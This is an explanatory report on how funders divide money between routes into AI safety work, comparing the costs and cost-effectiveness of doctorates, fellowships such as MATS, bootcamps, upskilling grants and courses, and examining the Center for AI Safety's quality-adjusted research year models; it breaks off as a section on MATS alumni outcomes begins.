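# How funders divide money between routes into AI safety work

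## Routes into AI safety work and who pays for them

AI safety work is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing very large-scale harm through misuse, loss of human control or abrupt social change. Technical researchers try to make the systems trustworthy and controllable, while governance specialists work on the laws, standards and company practices that apply to them.

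Few people did either kind of work ten years ago, and some funders began paying to enlarge the field as well as to support the people already in it. They call this capacity building, which means spending to increase the number and skill of people in a field rather than to fund the work itself. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, which describes the AI fund of a large American grantmaker, lists capacity building beside technical research and governance. In practice, training and direct work often overlap. The same organisation, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, told applicants in its call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, that the programme was not mainly for direct work but that it expected many grants to contain some of both. A research fellowship, for example, both trains a person and produces a paper.

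A donor who wants more people in AI safety can pay for years of doctoral study or a few evenings of online discussion. In this report, a route is any such funded way into the field, and a programme is a particular organisation's offer within a route.

### The routes

The doctorate is the longest route, taking roughly three to six years depending on the country. Most entrants already have a strong degree in computer science, mathematics or, for governance, a social science. Funding covers a stipend and tuition, and sometimes computing and travel. The university supplies the supervisor, who may not know much about AI safety. By the end, the student should be able to choose good problems without help and should have produced a few papers. Some funders also pay for the postdoctoral years that follow.

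A mentored research fellowship fits part of that training into a few months. The fellow works on a single project under an experienced researcher, usually full time, and the money covers a stipend, computing, office space and the staff who run the cohort. The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers pitch project ideas and the fellows choose among them. It doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning, and has taken people from physics and cybersecurity. An organisation called Kairos runs SPAR, a remote mentorship programme, and the Centre for the Governance of AI offers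 a fellowship for future policy researchers. A fellowship should lead to a public piece of research and then to a job, a doctorate or, fairly often, another fellowship.

Bootcamps and online courses teach existing material. They last from a few days to a few months, and many participants take them alongside a job or studies. BlueDot Impact runs online courses for people new to the subject, and ARENA teaches the machine-learning engineering that technical safety research requires. Funding covers the curriculum and teachers, plus travel and housing for in-person bootcamps. Graduates seldom go straight into a research job and more often apply for a fellowship. People who advise newcomers commonly suggest that they do BlueDot, ARENA or SPAR before applying to MATS.

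An upskilling grant pays one person to study or retrain for AI safety work, outside any cohort. The typical recipient is a software engineer, policy official or recent graduate who needs some months of living costs to read, build a portfolio and apply for jobs. Nobody assigns the recipient a mentor or a timetable, so the result depends heavily on the person. Coefficient Giving runs the largest open scheme of this kind that is easy to find. The scheme's notice, *Career Development and Transition Funding*, describes it as open to individuals at any career stage. According to the grants directory Granted AI, it covers graduate study and professional training as well as self-study. An individual grant can therefore pay for a degree, so a funder who sorts spending by scheme name will sometimes count a student's grant as upskilling.

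Student groups and career advice reach people earliest. A university group might run a reading group for a term and then a weekend retreat, and a career adviser might speak to someone for an hour. Funding covers organisers' and advisers' pay, books, food and rooms. Most people who turn up will never work on AI safety, and the group or adviser succeeds if a few of them take the idea seriously enough to apply for something. 80,000 Hours is the best-known career advice organisation in this area. *Request for proposals effective careers*, Coefficient Giving's call for more such organisations, lists Probably Good and High Impact Professionals among those the funder already supports.

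People rarely take just one of these routes. Marius Hobbhahn received a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and later began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he started safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then paused the doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. A university, a grant fund and a fellowship can each list him among the people they supported, so adding up their lists would count him three times.

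### The payers

Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, is the most important private funder of these routes. It directed over \$1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include malaria and farm animals. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from \$46 million in 2024 to \$157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Most of that money pays for research, though grants to universities often support doctoral students too. A separate capacity-building team, whose 11 staff make up about a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, says it gave over \$150 million in 2025.

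That second figure is the closest thing the field has to an overall figure for spending on people, but the team's work is only mostly on AI. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, many university groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a journalism centre, shared offices in Berkeley and London, and a series of conferences. The published total is not broken down by route, such as fellowships or courses. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives another total, of more than 250 grants and \$400 million, for a fund that pays for research fellowships, field-building and career transitions. The director of the capacity-building programme leads that fund, so the two totals very probably overlap, and adding them would probably count some grants twice. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice of the capacity-building scheme, puts the average award at around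 \$300,000, with grants ranging from small sums for individuals to several years of support for an organisation.

For most of the past decade, individuals who wanted a small grant would apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. EA Funds, its parent organisation, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under \$35 million, or roughly \$43,000 each. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than four times that total in 2025 alone. The fund's outgoing lead manager explains in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund had few rivals when it began, and that other grantmakers have since set up large programmes, including career-transition grants. He and his colleagues also had other work they thought was more valuable.

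EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about \$1 million to start. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* puts the typical grant at \$10,000 to \$150,000 and includes training for researchers and practitioners among the fund's purposes. But the new managers mainly want to back founders, because they think the field already has plenty of fellowships and courses and too few organisations able to employ the people they train. Most of the old fund's remaining money, about \$2.8 million, is going to existing applicants and to longtermist projects, partly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together. Lightcone Commons expects to give out \$15 million to \$25 million in its first round, and individuals can apply. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges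 Fund is closing too, so small donors have lost a second option.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its rounds have grown from about \$2 million at the end of 2019, the first total in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, to \$34.33 million in 2025. Roughly \$29 million of the 2025 sum was for AI, and the rest was for biosecurity, longevity and other causes. Training bodies received a modest part. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists \$289,000 for MATS, \$200,000 for AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, and \$1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into the field. But \$994,000 of the PIBBSS sum is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only to the extent that other donors also give, so only \$20,000 did not depend on other donors. For 2026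 the fund planned \$10 million to \$20 million for the largest of its three main tracks.

Private money set aside for doctorates has become harder to find. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has supported doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers since 2021 through one scheme for technical safety and another for US-China AI governance. The institute's *Fellowships* says it will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme and gives no date for reopening, so students hoping to start in 2027 cannot count on this funding.

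AI companies have moved the other way. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered \$3,850 a week and about \$15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI followed with a pilot for outside researchers, scheduled to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and mentorship from the company's researchers. Over 35 percent of Anthropic's past fellows later joined Anthropic to work full time on safety, so the programme helps the company recruit as well as helping the field, a benefit that a foundation does not get from such a scheme. How much that should worry a donor depends on whether safety research is worth more inside a company or outside it, and people in the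 field disagree about that.

Government funding is the hardest to estimate. Bodies such as the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation support many doctoral students in computer science, including some who choose safety topics. These budgets are seldom labelled as AI safety, so there is no total to compare with philanthropic funding. Public funding still matters to private funders because a student who wins a private fellowship may already have had a public stipend available. In that case, the fellowship affects the topic or comfort of the doctorate more than whether it happens.

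### How to tell a good grant from a busy one

To compare a doctoral place with an online course, a funder has to ask what each would change in the world and how likely the change is. Expected impact puts the two together. It is the value of each way a grant might turn out, multiplied by the chance of that outcome and then added up:

expected impact = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

where each p is a probability and each v is the value of the matching outcome. Suppose one grant has a one-in-ten chance of producing a research group worth 100 units of good, and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected impact is 10 units, so it beats a safe grant worth 8, even though it will probably fail. The managers of the Transformative AI Fund reason this way when they predict that most of their grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional great success will pay for the rest. Coefficient Giving's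 favourite example is the \$250,000 it gave in 2019 to a side project run by students at Stanford. That project became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It is a striking case, but one success cannot establish the average return on early grants without a count of the similar student projects that came to nothing.

A programme's value here means its counterfactual effect, which is the outcome with the programme minus the outcome the same people would have had without it. If 4 of a course's 20 participants later work in AI safety, its placement rate, the share who end up in the field whatever the cause, is 20 percent. If 3 of those 4 would have entered the field anyway, the course's counterfactual effect is 4 − 3 = 1 person.

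In that subtraction, anyone can find the 4 by writing to former participants, provided they answer, but the 3 is a guess about how many would have entered the field without the course. A small error in that guess changes the result a lot. If the true number is 2, the course added two people instead of one, and if it is 4, the course added nobody.

Suppose the course costs \$60,000 and adds one person (the prices here are invented). The organisers ask for another \$30,000 to admit 10 more people from the waiting list. These applicants are weaker, and the funder thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the extra places will add one more person. The new money would then add a quarter of a person in expectation, at a rate of \$120,000 per person. This is the marginal return, or what the next dollar buys. The average for the enlarged course would be \$72,000 per person (\$90,000 divided by 1.25),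 so an organiser who reports only the average will make the expansion look much better than it is. Coefficient Giving says it aims for an extra dollar to do about the same amount of good in any of its funds, and that where it does not, money should move to the fund with the higher return.

A funding bar is the lowest expected impact per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant. If the bar in this example is one added person per \$100,000, the funder should pay for the original 20 places and turn down the other 10. The bar depends on how much money a funder has and what else it could support, so the same course can meet it one year but not the next. A deadline can also lower the bar. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund chose their plan for winding it up partly because they could spend the remaining money without lowering their bar very much.

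## Choosing a unit of output and building the estimate

A funding bar of one added person per \$100,000 counts an engineer who leaves after a year the same as a professor who goes on to train ten students. This does little harm when a funder compares two similar courses, but more when it compares a course with a doctorate, because the two routes produce different kinds of people at different times. The funder then needs a unit that reflects those differences, though every available unit leaves something out.

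### Units a funder can count

A programme's own activity is the easiest thing to count. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports about 579,000 hours of engagement with its content in 2024, and 1,317 advising calls with an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7. These figures measure how much people used the service and how useful they found it, but not whether anyone changed jobs.

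Placements come closer to what a funder wants. The same review counts 142 people who got an opportunity in 2024 that they had found on the organisation's job board. Staff think the true number could be up to three times higher, because reports of placements arrive late and are incomplete. For their headhunting service, which draws up lists of candidates for employers, they count only placements in which the search made some difference. They knew of 24 after 491 searches. A plain placement count doesn't show whether the service made a difference, how good the person's work is, when it begins or how long it lasts.

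80,000 Hours spent years on a more ambitious count. It recorded a "significant plan change" when someone reported that they had shifted their career plans because of the organisation and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff rated each change by the counterfactual impact they expected from it. The ratings included 0.1, 1 and 10, and at the end of 2017 the organisation decided to add 100 and 1,000. Staff added up the ratings to get a total of "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", so three changes rated 10 and forty rated 1 would make 70.

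The *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reports that the organisation had recorded more than 130 changes rated 10 by the end of 2018. A change rated 100 usually meant a move into a more senior position. Donors and researchers asked by staff typically valued getting someone into such a position one to three years sooner at more than \$1 million in extra donations.

With weights like these, a few cases can dominate the total. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that when Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaking analyst, questioned some of the people behind the highest-rated changes, several gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than its evaluation had claimed. She estimated that the evaluation had overstated the organisation's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Five changes rated 100 or more, which together had carried at least as much weight as fifty changes rated 10, failed the stricter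 standard that followed.

Staff's standard for a 10 also drifted upwards during 2018, and they thought this made the year's count about 20 percent too low. Many donors did not find the totals useful. In 2019 the organisation began replacing the system with a close study of the few largest changes and a quicker count of ordinary ones. 80,000 Hours reported 11 net new large changes and 188 ordinary ones for 2020, without combining them into one total.

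A rating of 100 combines judgements about how good the person is, how much the job matters, how soon they reached it and what they would have done otherwise. If the rating turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell from the number which judgement was wrong.

Citations avoid most of this, since anyone can look them up. But papers take time to collect citations, and those on crowded topics get more than those on neglected ones. Much of the safety work inside companies and governments never becomes a paper. Citations are a better measure for an established research group than for a course whose students have published nothing.

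Reduction in risk is closest to what the funder wants, and it puts research and policy on a single scale. The usual unit is the basis point, or one hundredth of a percentage point off the probability of a catastrophe. To use it, a funder has to estimate how much a year of research lowers that probability, and there is no good way to measure this. Suppose two funders agree that a grant will produce 50 years of research. One thinks 1,000 years of research remove one basis point of risk, and the other thinks it takes 100,000 (both numbers are invented). They will value the same grant at 0.05 and 0.0005 basis points. But if each applies a single rate to all research, they will rank research programmes in the same order. To compare research programmes with each other, they can therefore skip the conversion to basis points and count research years.

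### The quality-adjusted research year

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the fullest published attempt to count research years, a set of models it had commissioned to compare its own programmes with other people's. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers the student programmes, and a companion analysis covers events and prizes for working researchers. Both measure output in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

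One QARY is 2,000 hours of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field, working now and at peak productivity. The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep AI systems working properly on inputs designed to fool them. A year of research counts for more or less than one QARY depending on how it differs from this reference year.

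For one participant, the total over a career is:

QARYs per participant = s × a × Σ (Lₜ × Rₜ × Pₜ × Dₜ × Kₜ), for years t = 0 to 60

- s is scientist-equivalence, the weight for the type of researcher. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1.
- a is ability, where 1 is the average for machine-learning researchers.
- Lₜ is labour, the share of a full working year that the person spends on research in year t.
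- Rₜ is the relevance of the topic, where adversarial robustness is 1.
- Pₜ is productivity compared with the person's own peak.
- Dₜ is the time discount, which makes later research count for less.
- Kₜ is the chance that the person still works in AI.

The original formula uses an integral instead of the yearly sum, which makes little difference here. The weights for researcher type, ability and relevance are all exchange rates. Giving an engineer a weight of 0.1 means the funder would trade ten hours of an engineer's research for one otherwise similar hour of a scientist's.

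The benefit is the programme's counterfactual effect, measured in QARYs:

benefit = number of participants × (QARYs each with the programme − QARYs each without it)

Dividing the benefit by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per \$1 million, which is how the Center reports its results.

Its simplest example is a programme that spends \$200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, so s is 0.02. They graduate in two years and work until year 60, which makes 58 years. With the programme, they would spend those years on adversarial robustness. Without it, they would work on something the Center considers irrelevant to safety, so R would be zero. Every other factor is set to 1. Each student is then worth:

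0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme, and 0.02 × 1 × 0 = 0 without it.

The programme spends \$200,000 on ten students, who produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per \$1 million. This figure equals the number of years in the career because \$200,000 produces 0.2 of a scientist in expectation, so \$1 million produces one. The example is very generous because it assumes that the scientist never has a slow year or leaves the field, and that research in year 60 is worth as much as research this year.

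### Four student programmes

The Center then applied the full formula to four programmes. The Atlas Fellowship brought selected high-school students together for 10 days and gave them scholarships. MLSS was the Center's own summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates. The student group is a composite of several well-funded, intensive groups at top universities. The last programme paid stipends to undergraduates who had a safety research project to join. The table adds the factors in stages and gives each result in QARYs per \$1 million.

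| Factors included so far | Atlas Fellowship | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career path and type of researcher | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

In the first row, every participant is worth 1.16 QARYs, as in the simple example, so the programmes differ only in cost and headcount. The published totals imply that the \$9 million Atlas budget covered roughly 110 students at about \$80,000 each, and the \$50,000 stipend budget covered 24 people at about \$2,000 each.

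The second row uses a separate path for each group instead of the flat 2 percent. A student has to pursue safety research seriously, perhaps get into a leading doctoral programme, and then get a job at a strong research institution. Someone who finishes a doctorate is worth about 0.67 of a scientist on average, compared with 0.1 as a student. The weight of 10 for professors matters a lot, since a 5 percent chance of becoming one would add 0.5. Stipends gain the most from this step, rising more than fourfold, while the student group falls slightly.

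Relevance accounts for most of the differences in the third row. Average ability is similar for most groups, at about 0.9 for MLSS, 1 for the stipends and the student group's undergraduates, and 1.1 for Atlas, but it is about 1.5 for the student group's doctoral members. MLSS gains least because the modellers thought it would change what its students later worked on by relatively little.

The last row lowers every figure because most of these students would do their research years later, and the Center cut the value of research by 20 percent for each year of delay. The figure for Atlas, which had the youngest participants, falls about seventyfold. Those for MLSS and the stipends fall about fiftyfold. The student group's figure falls only about twentyfold because some of its members had already begun their doctorates.

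In the final estimate, the stipends score 72 times as much per dollar as Atlas. They already score 37 times as much in the first row, before any judgements about research. Most of the gap therefore comes from cost per head, which a funder can check against a programme's accounts. The student group and the stipends, however, start almost level, and the gap between them comes from the modellers' opinions about careers and topics.

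The Atlas result also needs some caution. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers made their own estimates and leaned towards optimism where they were unsure. The modellers counted only technical safety research, although Atlas was mainly about reasoning well and had wider aims.

### Events for researchers and direct funding

Events for people who already do research score much higher under the same formula. The Center examined three such events connected with NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and compared them with paying a researcher directly.

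| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per \$1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | \$65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop | \$110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social | \$5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| A scientist for one year | \$500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A doctoral student for five years | \$250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Taken literally, the table implies that funders should pay for social events. The event it lists cost about \$15 per guest, and many of the guests were professors, each with a weight of 10. The modellers assumed that attending would shift each guest's later research very slightly towards safety and that the shift would last for years. The result is huge because the model multiplies this tiny change by several hundred established researchers and divides by a very small cost.

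One reader went through the code and found that the estimate came to about half a QARY per guest, or six months of full-time research by an average scientist. The headcount was the organisers' rough estimate of how many people stayed longer than five minutes. It is hard to believe that one such evening produces six months of research per guest, and the modellers had no before-and-after record of the guests' work to support it. Even if the estimate were right, a funder with \$5 million could not fund a thousand such evenings at the same conference, so the marginal return would soon fall far below 29,000.

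The two baselines at the bottom of the table are meant to show what a funder could get by paying for research directly. In both, the money moves someone from irrelevant work to studying trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system and set off by a trigger. The Center gave this topic a relevance of 10. It also gave the scientist and the student an ability of 10, as if the funder could reliably pick out unusually productive people. Multiplying the two gives 100 QARYs for a scientist's year, and small reductions for timing and productivity bring that to 84.

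The estimate for the student's five years starts from the same 100. Someone halfway through a doctorate is about half as productive as at their peak, a student's labour counts as 0.1, and later years are discounted. This gives roughly 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5, where the last 0.5 is the average discount over the five years. The more exact calculation gives 8.7.

Based on these figures, funding a doctorate is about a fifth as cost-effective as paying a scientist's salary. This comparison alone may not be enough for a funder to choose between routes.

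### How far the results depend on the weights

The doctorate scores low mainly because a student's labour is counted as 0.1 of a scientist's. If it counted as half, the benefit would be five times larger, at 43.5 QARYs. Dividing by \$0.25 million gives 174 QARYs per \$1 million, the same as for the scientist.

For students whom the same calculation describes as ten times more able than their field, an average weight of 0.1 looks too low, and 0.5 seems more reasonable. A reply in the discussion of the models defends 0.1 on the ground that few students ever become scientists, and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD graduate. But citations accumulate over a career, so a scientist's total is a poor measure of how much more they do in a year. The calculation also counts a student's inexperience twice, first through the 0.1 and again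 by halving their productivity, so an hour of work in the middle of a doctorate is worth a twentieth of a scientist's best hour. That is fair for some doctoral students, who need a lot of supervision, but it looks too low as an average for this group.

The calculation also counts only work done during the funding period. In the student programmes, nearly all the value comes from what people do after they graduate, but the doctoral baseline leaves that out. Suppose the grant also creates a one-in-ten chance that the graduate will stay on the topic for the rest of their career. Under the Center's weights, including 0.67 for a new doctor, that chance is worth up to about 10 more QARYs, which would roughly double the doctorate's score. The scientist's year has the same cut-off, but the same allowance would raise its score by less than half.

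The scientist and the doctoral student in the baselines also have an assumed ability of 10, compared with about 1 for students in the other programmes, which gives the baselines a large advantage. If their ability were also 1, their scores would drop to about 17 and 3.5. MLSS, at 19, would then narrowly beat paying a scientist, and even Atlas, at 4.7, would beat funding the doctorate. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* concludes that Atlas and MLSS lag behind direct funding, but this depends on assuming that a funder can spot exceptional researchers and the programmes can't.

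A reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code but could not find it. Every ability setting in the parameter files was 1, and so were the averages the code produced. A relevance of 10 alone cannot produce the scientist's 84 QARYs, so the missing factor must enter somewhere else, perhaps as part of another setting. Until someone traces it, a funder should rebuild the baselines by hand before reusing them.

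Relevance can change the results more than any of this. Under the Center's weights, a 10 percent chance of moving someone from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of 100 is worth the same as a 1 percent chance of moving them to one with a relevance of 1,000. Experts disagree about the relevance of topics by margins of that size. The modellers accept that two reasonable views could produce results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

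One of the Center's hypothetical programmes is a prize much like the Trojan Detection Challenge, except that the award is \$15,000 smaller and the topic is how to make AI systems averse to power. The Center gives that topic a relevance of 100. The hypothetical prize scores 9,900 per \$1 million, against 390 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, and the change of topic accounts for a factor of ten. Most of that advantage would disappear for a funder who thought the two topics equally important.

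The evidence behind the relevance figures was thin. For the professional events, the modellers asked practitioners what they thought participants had worked on and how the event might have changed that work, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They knew this method was weak, and recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of similar people who had not taken part. Most of the other inputs in both analyses were also quick second-hand guesses.

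The modellers ran their own tests, moving fixed costs up and down by a factor of about three, wages and job prospects by about a third, and the gap between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about three. The results for the student programmes were fairly stable. Only the student group's result moved by as much as a factor of three, and it did so when the gap between types of researcher changed. But the tests mostly varied the less disputed inputs, so this stability is not very reassuring. A threefold change in the student weight, which is within the range they tested, would take the doctoral baseline from 35 to about 110.

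Neither set of models counts policy work. A fellowship that places its graduates in a government's AI team would score zero, however good they were, unless they also did technical research. The Center had limited what it set out to measure and did not claim that policy work was worthless. But if a funder used these models to compare a governance fellowship with a technical one, the choice of unit would determine the result.

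### Converting someone else's figures

Once a unit has a name, people start converting other results into it, as Holton did in a forum comment. Holton had assessed AI Safety Camp and estimated that it cost about \$30,000 per new researcher. If each new researcher does 10 quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of work (QARYs), the camp produces 333 QARYs per \$1 million. That is almost the same as the Center's 340 for undergraduate stipends. Holton compared it with MLSS, although the Center's published figure for that course is 19.

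The 333 does not belong in the Center's table. With value falling by 20 percent a year, even an endless career adds up to only five present-day years, so 10 is impossible. Ten years of work starting now come to about 4.5. The Center also counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton accepted both points, assumed that half the camp's new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the rest:

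333 × 0.45 × 0.5 = about 75 QARYs per \$1 million

A three-year wait before the research begins would halve that again, to about 38. So the first estimate was too high by a factor of four to nine under the Center's own rules for timing and type of researcher.

Even 38 isn't comparable with the Center's 340, because Holton's calculation has no separate weight for the topic. If the camp's alumni went into research that the Center rates at 10, their score would be 380. If some of them would have done the same research without the camp, the score would fall. The Center's 340 includes a figure, good or bad, for both factors. A funder who wants to compare the camp with stipends has to go back to the participants and fill in every factor in the formula, starting with what they work on and when they begin.

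### Building an estimate now

The Center's numbers are more than three years old. The Center has since replaced MLSS with another course, and Atlas was already planning to cut its stipends when the models came out. A reader asked whether the Center had changed its own spending because of the results or still used the approach, which is worth knowing before using any of the figures. Later writing doesn't always start from a calculation; *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues partly from first principles. The method is still useful because it separates the judgements, so two people who disagree about a programme can find which factor they disagree about.

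A funder building a new estimate can often leave factors out. If two fellowships send similar people into similar jobs at the same time, the weights for type of researcher, relevance and timing are the same for both and cancel. The funder then only needs to estimate how many people each fellowship adds per dollar. Comparing a fellowship with a doctorate requires more factors, because the timing differs and the type of researcher may differ too. Relevance still cancels if both lead to the same topics.

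Suppose an estimate is the product of six factors, each of which could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will offset others, so the likely error in the product is about 3 to the power of √6, or roughly fifteenfold, rather than three multiplied by itself six times. With that much error, the difference between the Center's 140 for a student group and 170 for a scientist is too small to matter. The 72-fold gap between stipends and Atlas deserves more attention, especially because so much of it comes from the bills.

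For policy work, the funder can set an exchange rate and write it down. Suppose it decides that a year of work by a good policy specialist is worth three QARYs, and that a governance fellowship adds 20 such years, already discounted for timing, for \$500,000. The fellowship then scores 60 QARYs, or 120 per \$1 million. Someone who thinks a policy year is worth only one QARY can change the rate and get 40 per \$1 million. The Center's tables in effect used a rate of zero.

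## What each route costs and where its participants go

A funder who has chosen a unit of output still has to divide it by cost. Programmes advertise the costs that applicants care about, such as the stipend, but these may be only half the full cost of a place. Placement rates tend to be too high, because former participants with good jobs are easier to find and more willing to answer a survey.

### Adding up the full cost

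The full cost of a place includes everything that goes into it, whoever pays:

full cost per participant = direct costs + (shared costs ÷ number of participants) + unpaid time

Direct costs are what a programme spends on one person, such as a stipend, tuition, housing, travel and computing. Shared costs cover staff, teachers, offices and the selection of applicants. Unpaid time comes mostly from mentors. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Ryan Kidd of MATS confirmed that its mentors are volunteers. Time they spend with fellows is time they can't spend on research, so the examples below count it as a cost of \$150 an hour. That rate is an assumption and probably low for a senior researcher at an AI company.

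For summer 2026, MATS offered a 12-week fellowship with a \$15,000 stipend, a \$12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager, who helps fellows plan their projects and meet deadlines. MATS gives dollar amounts only for the stipend and computing budget, so the other costs here are assumptions.

| Item | Cost per fellow | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | \$15,000 | MATS terms |
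| Computing | \$12,000 | MATS terms, if the fellow spends it all |
| Housing and meals | \$10,800 | Assumed: \$900 a week |
| Travel | \$1,500 | Assumed |
| Research manager | \$3,500 | Assumed: \$150,000 a year, shared by ten fellows |
| Office, selection and other staff | \$8,000 | Assumed |
| Mentor's time | \$3,600 | Assumed: two hours a week at \$150 |
| Total | \$54,400 | |

About 75 percent of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months after the first 12 weeks, also fully funded. Stipend and computing come to \$2,250 a week in the first 12 weeks. If the extension costs the same per week, it adds about \$44,000 per starting fellow for 26 weeks, or \$88,000 for 52 weeks, given that three-quarters of fellows continue. That brings the full cost per starting fellow to between \$98,000 and \$142,000, before any extra housing or staff. A funder who judges the fellowship by its fellows' later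 careers but counts only the 12-week cost will underestimate its cost by about half.

Anthropic's fellowship costs more upfront. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports that the cohorts due to begin in late September 2026 have the same US stipend and computing budget as that year's earlier cohorts. Over four months, the stipend comes to about \$65,000 per fellow and the computing budget to about \$60,000, a total of about \$125,000, excluding staff, offices and mentors. Fellows in Britain get £2,310 a week instead of \$3,850, so the cost also depends on where they work.

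ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to move into AI safety, and kept that format, free to participants, for summer 2026. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there at the time, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average. With about 20 participants, that is €1,500 per person. The largest expense is pay for teachers, assistants and a cook, followed by the venue. The cheapest bootcamps cost about €22,000, or €1,100 per participant. A larger one, planned for 30 people, cost about €40,000. Only 26 came, which raised the cost per participant from about €1,330 to about €1,540.

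It isn't clear from the interview whether the average includes ML4Good's two full-time staff. If it doesn't, and each costs €60,000 a year (an assumption), they add €500 per participant (€120,000 ÷ 240), bringing the full cost to about €2,000. This counts 240 participants across the 12 bootcamps planned for that year, close to the 250 students a year that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says ML4Good reaches. Participants also give up eight days and do 10 to 20 hours of preparation without pay.

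ARENA's bootcamp lasts four or five weeks and costs several times as much per person. A reader of one of its reports pointed to a public grant of £245,895 for the cohort, or roughly £8,000 for each of about 30 participants. ARENA pays for travel and accommodation.

**A doctoral place.** In 2023 the Center for AI Safety used \$250,000 for five years in its models, or \$50,000 a year. If that leaves out computing and supervision, a funder might add \$5,000 a year for computing and \$6,750 for a supervisor who gives the student an hour a week for 45 weeks:

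(\$50,000 + \$5,000 + \$6,750) × 5 = \$308,750

At the same yearly rates, a three-year doctorate costs \$185,250. Stipends and fees vary so much between countries and universities that a funder should use the figures in the student's offer instead.

Government funding makes the cost of a doctorate harder to calculate. In a made-up example, a public scheme pays a student \$40,000 a year and a foundation adds \$10,000. Over five years the foundation spends \$50,000, which is only part of the doctorate's full cost. It can reasonably use \$50,000 as its own cost, but then it can count only the difference its money made, not the whole value of the doctorate.

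The main cost of an **upskilling grant** is living expenses. In summer 2023, MATS paid its fellows \$4,800 a month, and at that rate six months of study cost \$28,800. Assuming another \$3,000 for a desk and computing, and \$1,500 for the grantmaker's time on this and rejected applications, the total is \$33,300. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was higher, at roughly \$43,000, but the fund also paid for research and for organisations. The grant costs about \$5,600 a month, compared with nearly \$20,000 for the first 12 weeks of MATS, partly because it buys no mentor, housing or staff.

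An online course is far cheaper than any of these. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* puts the cost at roughly £440 per student. One person spent three months running the logistics, and two people spent two weeks reading applications. BlueDot has since automated most of that work but now pays teaching fellows to lead the discussions, so the current cost could be higher or lower.

Dividing a grant by a headcount can make a programme look too cheap or too expensive. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* records a grant of £114,504 in January 2025. Spread over 250 students, this is £458 each, about a third of the average that Oliveira gave, probably because the grant covered only some of the bootcamps. BlueDot Impact has raised \$71 million and trained over 10,000 people, which would be \$7,100 per person. But it may not have spent all that money, and some of it goes to people who are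 changing careers or starting projects.

### What MATS alumni do afterwards

Readers can interpret a placement rate only if they know when it was measured, what counts as a placement and how many people's outcomes are missing. MATS's published alumni data show how much each of these matters.

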